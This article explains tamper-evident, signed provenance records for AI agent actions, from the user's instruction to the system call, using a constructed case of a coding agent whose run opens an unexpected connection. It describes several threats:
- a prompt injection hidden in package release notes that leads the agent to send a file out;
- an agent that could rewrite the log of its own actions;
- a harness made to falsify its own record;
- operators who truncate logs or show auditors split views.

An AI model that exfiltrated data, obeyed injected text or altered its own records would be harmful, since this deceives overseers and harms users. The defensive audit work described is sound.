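# Cryptographically signed records of AI agent actions, from instruction to system call

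## What is a signed record of an agent's actions, and why is an ordinary log not enough?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and that acts through tools, for instance by running commands, editing files or calling online services. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The software around the model, called the harness, assembles the model's input, reads its output and executes the requested actions.

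A signed record of an agent's action is a log entry that a named party has digitally signed, so that other people can check who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Linked together, these records form a provenance chain, which leads from an effect (a deleted file, a payment, a network connection) back to the instruction behind it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a broader audit trail that runs from a model's training data to its deployment and includes who approved each step, whereas a provenance chain can cover a single run lasting a few minutes.

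Many agents already keep a log. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a plaintext file on the local machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The file is useful for resuming a session or finding a bug, but it is weak evidence in a dispute, because anyone with write access can edit it and the software that took the actions also wrote the log.

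### From an instruction to a system call

In a hypothetical case, a user tells a coding agent to update the dependencies (the outside packages a program relies on) and run the tests in `/srv/app`, a directory on a server that the user's employer runs. The model requests one shell command, `npm update && npm test`. The command starts several processes, reads files, and opens one unexpected network connection, to 203.0.113.7. The tests pass and the agent reports success. Days later, somebody notices the connection and asks where it came from.

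The instruction first reaches the harness, which builds a much longer text around it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, does this. The harness places several items before the user's message, including a description of the sandbox (the limits on what shell commands may touch), any instructions from configuration files, and the working directory. It also sends a list of available tools. OpenAI's server then adds its own system message and sets the order of the opening items. The user therefore writes one sentence of the input, the vendor and the operator supply much of the rest, and the model provider adds a part that the harness does not control.

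The next step normally happens on the model provider's machines. The model turns the input into an output but executes nothing itself. The output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with named arguments. In the constructed case, the output names the shell tool, the command and the directory `/srv/app`.

The harness runs on a machine that the operator controls. It parses the model's request, runs the command, appends the result to the earlier input and queries the model again. It repeats this until the model returns a message with no tool call, and Bolin notes that a single turn could include hundreds of calls. Some calls leave the machine, because Codex can use OpenAI's web search service and tools on servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The Codex sandbox does not cover the MCP tools,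 so their suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

When the harness runs a shell command, the shell starts a process for the package manager, which starts further processes. These processes can open a file or a connection only by making a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Linux manual's *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as "the fundamental interface between an application and the Linux kernel". On Linux, a process uses `execve` to run a program, `open` to open a file and `connect` to reach a network address. The operator administers the kernel, but the code that makes the calls may come from a package published by a stranger.

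A log of tool calls records the text of a shell command but not what the command did. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), a research assistant that logs its own tool calls, describes shell commands as opaque for this reason, and compares the working folder before and after each command to find out what it did. This comparison detects changes to files but would miss a connection that changes no file. Kernel monitoring captures raw calls such as `connect` and `execve`, but *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, notes that it has no access to the user's request or the surrounding session. *AgentSight* (2025) attempts to close this gap by intercepting the agent's encrypted network traffic while also monitoring its system calls.

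### Four records for one connection

To link the connection to 203.0.113.7 with the user's sentence, an auditor would need four records:

1. The instruction: the user's exact words, who gave them and when, and what permission came with them.
2. The model output: what the model received, and the reply in which it requested the shell command.
3. The tool call: the command and arguments that the harness actually executed, the directory, the result, and the process that the harness started.
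4. The system calls: the process that called `connect`, the processes that started it in turn, the destination and the time.

Each record must also point to the one before it. Codex already does part of this by giving every tool call an identifier and repeating it on the result. The kernel receives no such identifier by default, so linking the fourth record to the third is the difficult step.

The contents matter as much as the links. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of the field, lists what a tool-call record must hold: the tool, its schema (the formal description of the arguments it accepts), the argument values, the result, and the later steps that used the result. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the returned data, so nobody can reconstruct the action. An entry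 reading "shell command, exit code 0" would be just as useless for tracing a stray connection.

With all four records, the auditor can start to separate explanations that look identical from outside. The model may have written the address into a command. A freshly updated package may have contacted its author's server. A test may have called a live service, or an unrelated program on the same machine may have opened the connection while the agent was working. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction between asking "what happened?" and "what caused this action?". It also warns that a requirement for every component along the way to sign its own contribution cannot always be enforced when the components come from different suppliers.

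### What a hash, a signature and an attestation do

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a constructed case in which a firm's mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers, so that an auditor can confirm that the file sent is the one somebody approved. A hash contains no secret and doesn't identify who made it. Someone who edits a log can compute new hashes for the edited version, so a hash protects a record only if an earlier copy of the hash is kept where the editor can't reach it. Hash chains and transparency logs build on that principle.

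A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards institute NIST, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's formal standard, *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, adds that the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party, and an auditor is in that position. But a key holder can also sign a false statement. And if the harness holds the key, whoever controls the machine it runs on in practice holds the key too.

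An attestation is a signed statement from a machine's hardware about which software the machine loaded. A protected part of the machine hashes programs as they load and signs the hashes with a key that the machine's administrator should not be able to extract. An auditor who knows the hash of an approved recorder (the component that logs what happens on the machine) can then check that the machine loaded the approved version and no altered copy. The attestation does not rule out a bug in the approved version or a break-in after the machine started.

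### The party under audit usually writes the log

Six parties have a stake in the constructed case. The user gives the instruction. The vendor supplies the agent and often runs it too. The operator, here the employer, runs the agent and keeps its logs. The model provider runs the model, and tool services execute the calls that leave the machine. The auditor comes in afterwards and has seen none of these events. One organisation can have several of these roles. When a developer uses Claude Code on a laptop, Anthropic is typically both vendor and model provider, and the developer is both user and operator.

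Nian and colleagues describe responsibility as a chain from user to agent to skill (a packaged set of instructions for the agent) to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval in between. The evidence is also scattered along this chain. Ojewale and colleagues describe investigators who have to piece together a timeline from configuration files, build logs and email threads, and observe that no single organisation controls a model's whole lifecycle.

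An auditor usually receives the harness's log, which the operator exports from the operator's own disk. If the question is whether the operator's agent overstepped, the main evidence comes from the party under suspicion. If the log is a plaintext session file, the agent may also be able to alter it. Anthropic explains that Claude Code can run any command that the user could run, so the agent could rewrite the record of its own actions unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents it.

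*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen keep nothing of the kind, and the other three keep an append-only log that the framework itself writes, one of them with a checksum. A language model assessed the frameworks, quoting file and line for each verdict. A second model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that met the test. No human re-checked this property, so the split between thirteen and three deserves some caution, but the general finding is hard to doubt because two independent readings turned up no exception.

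### Unaltered, authentic, true, complete

People who ask whether they can trust a log may want to know whether its entries have changed since they were written, who wrote them, whether they are true, or whether any are missing.

A cryptographic signature shows who wrote a single log entry and whether it has been altered since, as long as the private key has stayed private. Nian and colleagues grade logs from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed. These grades cover only what happens to an entry after it is written, so an entry its writer invented can still reach the top grade.

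Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding agent, and made aider falsify the record as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, because nobody had altered the record after aider wrote it.

Omissions also happen when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per model reply. When a model sent three, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved a record containing neither the reply nor the rejection. The same team ran SWE-agent unmodified with a GPT-5.5 model and found tool calls missing from the saved record in 19 of 28 runs. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those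 33 came from SWE-agent. A reader given one of them could not have known it was misleading. Careful reading does not reliably identify altered records either. When the team changed one passage in each of 115 records, panels of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the untouched ones.

Zhao and colleagues borrow a long-standing distinction from financial auditing. ISA 315, an international auditing standard, treats "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) and "completeness" (every event is recorded) as separate assertions. In their constructed example, a firm hands over a signed, hash-chained agent log that passes verification. The log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway, which another team runs, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a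 person may have used the same account. Checking the signatures cannot show which happened. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on the more general result that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing was omitted.

Zhao and colleagues assume in their formal argument that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents one. The aider experiment shows that a harness can do both, so this assumption favors the operator. Even under it, a log from the operator alone does not show that every action was recorded.

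In the `/srv/app` case, a valid signature on the entry for `npm update && npm test` would show that the holder of the harness's key issued the entry and that it has not changed since. To find out whether the harness ran exactly that command, and whether it ran another one a minute later that opened the connection, the auditor needs a record from a source other than the harness. The mail gateway provided one for the emails. A recorder at the kernel could provide one for the connection, if the harness cannot control it.

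### User, operator and auditor want different records

The user in the constructed case has good reason to want a record, because it would show that they asked for an update and some tests, and not for a connection to anywhere else. But the record would also contain their words, their code and whatever the agent read along the way, and Pirch and colleagues note that sensitive data can appear in intermediate messages that the user never sees. Some customers are concerned enough about this that they don't let the provider store their data. OpenAI offers a setting called Zero Data Retention, under which it keeps a customer's decryption key but not their data. Bolin explains that Codex resends the whole conversation with each request partly so that OpenAI need not store it. An auditor could not then check the operator's log against the provider's copy of the conversation, because the provider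 would not have one.

The auditor would like every argument of every call, recorded by a writer outside the operator's control and kept for as long as a dispute might arise. Nian and colleagues show that if a rule depends on a field the log omits, nobody can decide from that log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events it contains. They also treat privacy as a limit on how anyone may collect and keep evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the independent writer keeps only the fields that the agreed test needs, with limits on access and retention. However, someone must settle the test in advance, and nobody will have written one for the sort of event that an unexpected connection represents.

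The operator has the most mixed interests in keeping a good record. Such a record can clear the operator when a package author or a tool service was at fault, and it makes failures easier to repair, but it can also be evidence against the operator. Under the rules that Zhao and colleagues set out, a single authenticated email without a grant (a permission that an authorisation server has issued) contradicts the claim that a person approved every email, provided the log of grants is complete. If the grant log is lost, the verdict on that email becomes "undecidable". This happens to one message in the constructed case, because a storage migration destroyed the log for that hour. An operator who keeps thorough records therefore runs a risk that a careless one partly avoids. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log as a failing in its own right, and they leave open who should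 bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle what happened.

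## How do hashes, signatures and outside witnesses expose tampering?

The employer in the constructed case keeps the agent's log on its own server and may later want to change an entry. Cryptography can't stop it from doing so. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that only physical media such as write-once disks or paper printouts prevent deletion, and that a cryptographic log can at best guarantee that somebody notices the tampering.

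### Chaining the entries

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. Write `H` for the hash function, `||` for joining two strings of bytes end to end, and `h_0` for a fixed starting value. Each new entry then gets the hash

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || record_i)
```

Suppose the log has three records: the user's instruction, the shell command `npm update && npm test`, and the result, "exit code 0". Next to them the log stores

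```
h_1 = H(h_0 || record_1)
h_2 = H(h_1 || record_2)
h_3 = H(h_2 || record_3)
```

The operator edits record 2, shortening its command to `npm test` to hide the update. An auditor who recomputes the hash from `h_1` and the new record 2 gets a value different from the stored `h_2`. The operator can overwrite `h_2` with the new value, but then `h_3` no longer matches, because it was computed from the old `h_2`. To hide the edit, the operator has to recompute every hash from `h_2` to the end of the log.

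**A deletion.** The operator removes record 2 and its hash. The auditor now computes `H(h_1 || record_3)`, which differs from the stored `h_3`.

If someone swaps records 2 and 3, the check fails at record 3, because that record now follows `h_1` but its hash was computed from `h_2`.

Removing record 3, the last in the chain, would go undetected, however, because records 1 and 2 still match their hashes. A hash chain therefore protects every record except the last. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested this by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Their hash chain exposed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry.

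The larger weakness is that the hash function is public, so anyone who holds the whole chain can change record 2 and recompute every later hash. Signing each hash keeps outsiders from doing this, but the operator has the signing key and can re-sign them all. A prototype from 2009, described below, added 1,750 signed entries per second on a single processor core, fast enough to rebuild a log of a million entries in under ten minutes. Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article on an open-source Python package that hash-chains an agent's actions, describes how an operator can delete an embarrassing day from the package's own chain and re-seal the file, which remains internally consistent.

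The operator cannot change a copy of `h_3` that somebody else already has. Most of the later inventions are ways to give other people such copies often enough, and to check a log against them efficiently.

### One record, one string of bytes

A hash is computed from exact bytes, and the same record can be written as bytes in more than one way. Agents' tool calls usually travel as JSON, a text format of named fields. To a program, `{"tool":"shell","dir":"/srv/app"}` and `{"dir":"/srv/app","tool":"shell"}` mean the same thing, but their hashes are different. If a database reorders the fields, or writes `1.0` as `1`, a record nobody tampered with fails its check. These false alarms also let a dishonest operator dismiss a real alarm as another formatting change.

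*RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) therefore defines a canonical form for JSON, one agreed way to write each record. The signer converts the record to that form and signs the result. The record can be sent in any layout, because the auditor converts it again before checking the signature. According to pkg.go.dev's *JSON Canonicalization*, the rules are to write basic values the way JavaScript does, accept only a restricted subset of JSON, and sort the field names.

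RFC 8785 writes numbers as JavaScript does, and JavaScript numbers represent every integer exactly only up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, an experimental recorder for agents on personal computers. PunkGo stamps each action with the time in nanoseconds since 1970, now about 1.8 × 10^18, so a developer using RFC 8785 would have to write the timestamp as text. Instead of JSON, Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic version of CBOR, a binary format, which fixes the order of fields and the encoding of numbers.

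### Keys that a thief cannot run backwards

Suppose the operator is honest, but an intruder takes over the server on Friday. The intruder could be a person, or a coding agent that has followed a malicious instruction in a web page. If the same key signs every entry, the intruder can use it to rewrite Monday's entries. To counter this, Schneier and Kelsey proposed changing the key after every entry and destroying the old one.

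Their scheme uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that works like a signature except that the checker needs the same secret key as the writer. The logging machine and a trusted server share a first key, `A_0`. Leaving out the encryption that the full scheme also applies, entry `j` works like this:

```
Y_j     = H(Y_(j-1) || entry_j)          the hash chain
Z_j     = MAC(A_j, Y_j)                  the check value
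A_(j+1) = H("Increment Hash" || A_j)     the next key
```

The machine then overwrites `A_j`. An intruder who finds `A_501` in memory can compute every later key, but cannot reverse the hash function to recover `A_500`, and so cannot make a valid check value for an altered entry 500. Cryptographers call this property forward integrity. The trusted server still has `A_0` and can derive all the keys. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with the first definition of forward integrity and with a similar scheme that uses evolving keys and numbered entries.

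Ma and Tsudik also found two attacks on these schemes. One is truncation, in which the intruder deletes the most recent entries, which show the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey expected the server to notice at its next contact with the machine. Ma and Tsudik reply that the server can notice only if it knows how many entries to expect, and it can't know that when the log grows whenever something happens. The intruder can't add valid entries to the shortened log, because the key for its next position no longer exists. The log therefore gets no new entries after the attack, which might look odd on a busy machine.

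The other attack works because a person who reads the log before the server has received it asks the server to verify only the latest check value. An intruder who arrived at entry 500 can alter entry 400, recompute the hash chain from there, and use the current key to produce a valid check value for the newest entry. The old check values for entries 400 to 499 no longer match, but this goes undetected until the server has the full log and tests each one. Ma and Tsudik's remedy combines every new signature into a single running signature and erases the separate ones. To remove an entry, the intruder would have to extract its signature from the combined one, which is computationally infeasible.

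Evolving keys don't restrain an operator who intends to cheat from the start, because the operator can copy the first key before the log begins and use it to forge every later entry. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a mailing-list message in which Kelsey himself says such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Evolving keys are therefore well suited to guarding against a hijacked agent on an honest company's server, but they add no protection against the company itself.

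### Short proofs from a tree of hashes

An auditor who kept yesterday's last hash can check today's log against it, but with a hash chain this means processing every entry added since. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event is in a chain of 80 million events takes 40 million hashes on average, or 800 MB. They proposed a history tree, a version of the Merkle tree that can also prove that a newer log extends an older one.

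With four records, the tree looks like this:

```
L1 = H(0 || record_1)   ...   L4 = H(0 || record_4)
N12  = H(1 || L1 || L2)
N34  = H(1 || L3 || L4)
root = H(1 || N12 || N34)
```

The leading 0 or 1 keeps anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. A change to any record changes the root. An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log. For record 3, the operator gives the auditor the record and two hashes, `L4` and `N12`. The auditor computes `L3` from the record, then `N34` from `L3` and `L4`, then the root from `N12` and `N34`, and compares the result with the root that the operator signed earlier.

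Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,000,000 records needs 20 levels, because 2^20 (1,048,576) is the first power of two above 1,000,000. With 32-byte hashes, the proof takes 640 bytes. A chain of the same length would need about 500,000 hashes on average, or 16 MB. Zhang's figure for PunkGo, 448 bytes (14 hashes) at 10,000 entries, fits the formula exactly.

Crosby and Wallach measured an average proof size of 3,100 bytes for random events in their log of 80 million. A single path of 27 hashes, at 20 bytes each, would take only 540 bytes. Their proofs are larger partly because they include a second path, to the newest entry, and partly because each node carries another 20 bytes of searchable attributes. These attributes let an auditor request every entry of one kind, such as all shell commands, and receive a proof that no matching entry in the log was left out.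 They also let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that nothing else was removed. In one test, Crosby and Wallach kept only the entries from a single host, 1.92% of the total, and the log shrank to 2.29% of its original size with its proofs intact.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one. Suppose an auditor has the root of the log when it held three records, `H(1 || N12 || L3)`, and the operator now presents the four-record root. The operator supplies `N12`, `L3` and `L4`. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. Because both calculations use the same `N12` and `L3`, the auditor knows that the first three records have not changed, without seeing any of them. Crosby and Wallach's consistency proofs, which they call incremental proofs, ranged from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the gap between versions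 grew from about two events to two million.

Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for the certificates that identify websites, uses both kinds of proof. Its version 2.0 specification, *RFC 9162*, adds a request that returns an inclusion proof and the matching consistency proof together. Certificate Transparency's signed tree heads are known as checkpoints in other systems.

Signing is fast enough for records of tool calls. The 2009 prototype logged 1,750 entries per second, even though it spent 83% of its time on signatures. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Help Net Security that the agent-run intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. That is about one action every 25 seconds. Records of system calls arrive far faster, but a logger can handle more of them by signing less often. Crosby and Wallach estimate 17,000 entries per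 second with one signature for every sixteen entries.

### Two auditors, two logs

An operator can also keep two trees that are identical except that the second omits the record of the connection to 203.0.113.7. The operator sends the signed root of the first tree to the insurer's auditor and the signed root of the second to the customer's auditor. Each auditor gets valid signatures, inclusion proofs and, as the logs grow, consistency proofs. Cryptographers call this a split view, or equivocation. When Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log at ten different points, neither the hash chain nor the tree exposed any of the forks, because each branch was internally consistent.

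The auditors can catch it only by comparing their checkpoints. If two checkpoints signed by the operator have the same size but different roots, the auditors can show them to anyone as proof of cheating. If the sizes differ, the auditors ask for a consistency proof between the two, which an operator who has cheated can't produce. Laurie describes this comparison in an earlier draft of the Certificate Transparency standard. Crosby and Wallach propose that everyone who submits an entry immediately pass the signed root to auditors. They also insist that every root have some chance of being audited, because an operator who knows that a root will never be audited is free to tamper with everything under it.

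For agent logs, the trouble is that auditors tend to arrive after the event and don't know one another. A witness does the comparing in advance:

1. The witness stores the operator's last checkpoint, which consists of the log's size, its root and the operator's signature.
2. The operator sends a new checkpoint with a consistency proof from the old one.
3. The witness checks the proof. If it holds, the witness countersigns the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. If it fails, the witness refuses and keeps both checkpoints as evidence.
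4. An auditor, perhaps years later, accepts only a log whose root carries the witness's countersignature.

The witness receives only a number and a hash, not the user's words or code. A simpler witness only stores checkpoints and leaves the comparison to the auditor. The halo-record witness described by Help Net Security keeps just the number of records and the latest hash, which is also enough to expose a truncated log. According to the article, a witness run by the vendor "proves integrity to you and nothing to your customer". Kuan has an interest in this argument because he plans to sell a hosted witness service, but the argument still holds.

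A single witness could collude with the operator, and requiring several makes that harder. If an auditor demands countersignatures from `k` out of `n` witnesses, a split view needs `k` signatures on each side, so at least `2k − n` witnesses must have signed both. One dishonest witness may be enough if the auditor requires three out of five, but it takes at least three if the auditor requires four.

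The operator can still rewrite anything it has added to the log since the last checkpoint, however many witnesses there are. If checkpoints go out hourly, the operator has up to an hour to notice the stray connection and delete its record before anyone outside has a hash that covers it. More frequent checkpoints leave less time for this but don't prevent it. Witnesses also can't reveal an action that never entered the log.

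Not every agent recorder comes with an outside witness. Zhang states that PunkGo exports its tree roots for outside comparison but does not yet implement the comparison. Zhang also states that PunkGo has no defence against someone with administrator rights, who could stop the recorder and rebuild the tree. When an agent runs on a personal computer, the computer's owner has those rights.

Organisations that distrust each other can also act as one another's witnesses. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a "hash lattice", in which logging machines write each other's current hashes into their own logs. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extended the idea to services that don't trust each other. An agent's harness could attach its latest hash to every call it sends to an outside tool service, which could log that hash. The operator would then need the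 service's help to rewrite the history before the call.

### Proving when

A chain shows the order in which the operator added records, but the times in them come from the operator's own clock. A timestamping authority supplies an independent time. The operator sends it a hash, and the authority signs that hash together with the current time, using a format from the internet standard RFC 3161, without ever seeing the record. An older method, which needs no authority, is to publish hashes in a newspaper. Crosby and Wallach describe how Surety, a commercial service influenced by Haber and Stornetta's early work on hash chains, publishes its latest hash this way once a week.

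A timestamp proves only the latest time a record could have been written. If a record is timestamped at noon on Tuesday, the operator could have written it at 11:59 about something that supposedly happened in March. To prove the earliest time, the operator must include something in the record that nobody could have known beforehand, such as the latest root of somebody else's public log. With both, an auditor can tell that the record was written between two times, but the event it describes may have happened earlier or never happened.

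### When the history is not a line

Agents often do several things at once. A model may request three file reads in one reply, which the harness runs in parallel, or an agent may hand part of the job to a sub-agent with its own loop and log. A single hash chain records these events in the order they finish, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that an earlier event caused a later one.

The usual solution is for a record to contain the hashes of all its direct causes, its parents, in place of one predecessor:

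```
h = H(parent_1 || parent_2 || ... || record)
```

In the constructed case, suppose the model asks for `npm update` and a read of the project's configuration file in the same reply. The records of both actions list the model's output as their parent. The model's next output depends on both results, so its record lists both as parents. The version-control system Git links the successive states of a project in the same way. The graph can't contain a loop, because a record's hash must exist before another record can include it. A record's parents need a fixed order, for the same reason that JSON fields do.

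A sub-agent's log and the main agent's log should link to each other. The sub-agent's first record points to the record in which the main agent delegated the task. If this is the only link, the operator can delete the sub-agent's whole log and the main log will still verify, so the main agent's next record should include the sub-agent's final hash. A graph also has many records that no later record refers to, where a chain has only one, and any of them can be deleted unnoticed. Putting every record into a single hash tree as well solves this. The parent hashes show which record led to which, and the tree's root fixes the full set.

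Bindschaedler and colleagues do roughly this in Agent Flight Recorder. It records all events on one machine in a single sequence, marks those that ran at the same time, and stores with each delegated task the hash of the parent event in the other agent's log. The researchers tested it on an incident they had constructed, with queries they wrote themselves, asking whether another agent had delegated a destructive action. A text search for "delegation" in a plain log returned 13 entries, one of them relevant, while following the parent hash led directly to the relevant event. They concede that part of the gain comes from having structured fields to search.

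### Agent Flight Recorder and the blockchain

Agent Flight Recorder is a Python prototype of about 1,500 lines that combines most of the techniques above and publishes its checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organisation controls. Each event has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the data the agent had used, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. The recorder encrypts the contents and stores them separately, so the chain and tree hold only hashes and basic details such as the tool's name and the time. During an audit, the operator can release the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest encrypted. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch could decrypt everything in it.

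The recorder groups events into batches, usually of 100, and builds a tree over each. It then combines the tree's root `M_t` with the result for the previous batch:

```
R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1))
```

Only the 32-byte `R_t` and a pointer to the previous one go onto the blockchain. If a whole batch is missing, the next batch's pointer has no target.

Recording an event took a median of 47.6 microseconds, against 20.3 for an ordinary JSON log. The full system therefore adds about 27 microseconds to plain logging; the 48 that the paper says it "adds" is the total. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The slowest 1% of events took around 30 milliseconds, which is still short compared with most tool calls, because the system also prepares and signs a blockchain transaction at every hundredth event.

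To find the price of publishing, the team ran 100 transactions on a test network and measured the computation that each one used. They then assumed a fee level, an Ether price of $2,500 and one event per second, which gives these costs for 100,000 events:

| Events per batch | Time exposed to rewriting | Ethereum's main chain | Cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
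| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The time column depends heavily on the assumed pace of actions. At one action every 25 seconds, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, a batch of 100 takes about 40 minutes to fill. An operator would do better to publish at fixed time intervals than after a fixed number of actions.

With the blockchain in place, the system caught every edit, deletion, reordering and fork that the team tried, but a working hash function guarantees most of this, and the team tried only ten positions for each attack in a single run. More usefully, the test showed that the tree caught changes to the final entry that the chain had missed, and that only the published roots exposed forks.

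Two companies in a dispute may never have agreed on a witness or a timestamping authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public blockchain makes such an agreement unnecessary. They accept that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler if the parties can agree beforehand, but they did not test any of these alternatives against their own system.

Even with a blockchain, auditors have to agree on which contract (the small program on the blockchain that stores the roots) and which sender address belong to the operator. Agent Flight Recorder leaves the operator to announce both. An operator who gave two auditors different addresses could show each of them a complete and consistent series of roots, recreating the split view. Witnesses have the same weakness if the operator can register a log twice under different names. In either case, the auditors have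 to get the operator's identity from a common source. The blockchain also stores whatever arrives, while a witness can refuse a checkpoint that contradicts the last one. If the operator loses the encrypted contents, the published hash proves only that some record once existed.

An outside witness looks like the better choice for the employer in the constructed case, because its insurer and customers can name one in their contracts. The blockchain makes more sense when one company's agent delegates work to the agent of a company it has never dealt with.

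### A common format for signed statements

So far each system has its own log and proofs, which is awkward when the evidence for one incident comes from a harness, a tool service and a mail gateway run by different organisations. The Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, addresses this problem. Its architecture was designed for software supply chains, where a supplier might state that a build passed a security scan, but it allows statements about any subject.

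An issuer, such as the tool service, signs a statement in a standard envelope that names the issuer and the subject. The issuer sends it to a transparency service, which authenticates the issuer, applies a published registration policy, and adds the signed statement to an append-only log. The transparency service returns a signed proof of inclusion. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, but it differs from the receipt that a tool service might sign for a call it has executed. The proof stays with the statement, so anyone who trusts the public keys of the issuer and the transparency service can check both offline.

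The architecture also requires that the log show everyone the same history, and that auditors be able to replay it to check whether the service followed its own policy. It still needs witnesses, because the transparency service could keep two logs. Auditors can use the same procedure for statements from any organisation to check who issued them and when they entered the log, but not whether they are true.

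## How can a record show who gave an instruction and what it permitted?

Suppose the user in the constructed case signs the request "update the dependencies and run the tests" with a key on their phone. During the update, the agent opens a package's release notes, where a stranger has hidden an instruction to send the project's configuration file to 203.0.113.7. The model treats this instruction as part of the job and requests a command that sends the file. The user's signature still verifies because nobody altered the signed request.

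An auditor who wants to know where this command came from, and whether the agent had permission to run it, needs three separate records:

- the text the user sent, which mentions no transfer;
- the full input the model received, which adds the system prompt, the release notes and the results of earlier tool calls;
- the permission under which the agent acted, for instance to run npm in `/srv/app` and connect only to the package registry.

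The user's text helps show that the user didn't ask for the transfer, but it doesn't explain the command. The model input includes the hidden line, which probably explains the command, but it doesn't show what the agent was allowed to do. The transfer is a breach because the agent had permission to connect only to the registry. If the operator had let the agent connect anywhere, the same transfer would have been permitted, even though the user never asked for it.

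*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* uses separate graphs for authority and content. The first shows who passed authority to whom, from the user through the operator and the agent to the tool. The second shows where each piece of content came from and where it can flow. A tool can appear in both. For example, an agent needs permission to read an email inbox, and reading it brings strangers' text into the model's input. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger puts instructions in that text so that the agent will carry them out with the user's authority.

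### Signed prompts and signed context

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, propose signing both the instructions and the agent's memory. Their "authenticated prompt" packages an instruction with its ancestry and a policy:

```
P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ)
σ = Sign(H(text || id || parent || policy || metadata), K_agent)
```

The agent signs even the root prompt, which holds the user's original request, with its own private key, `K_agent`. The signature therefore shows only that the agent's software presented the text as the user's request, and the text may differ from what the user asked. An auditor who distrusts the operator would want the user's own signature on the root, made on a device the operator doesn't control.

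As the agent works, it derives new prompts from earlier ones. From "analyze quarterly sales data" it might derive "search for revenue in Q4_report.pdf" and pass that to a tool or another agent. Each derived prompt includes the identifier, text and signature of its parent, and the same three items for the root, which is the user's original request. An agent that receives the prompt can see both its immediate instruction and the original request, however many agents are between them. The prompt stays small because it omits the prompts between the root and the parent. In a chain of five prompts, the last includes only the first and fourth, so an auditor has to find the second and third in a log.

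Each prompt's policy has a set `A` of allowed resources, a set `D` of denied resources and a set `C` of constraints, such as read-only access. A derived prompt combines its parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

```
A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org
D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org
C_child = the strictest constraints of the three
```

If the root allows only the package registry, a sub-agent's prompt can lose the registry but cannot gain 203.0.113.7.

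Rajagopalan and Rao state four theorems about such chains. Permissions never grow from parent to child. A resource denied at one level stays denied at every later level. The chain can't exceed a fixed length. No combination of tools can reach a resource that the root denies. Each proof takes only a line or two, because an intersection is never larger than the sets that went into it, and a union is never smaller. The theorems assume that every derivation uses these formulas.

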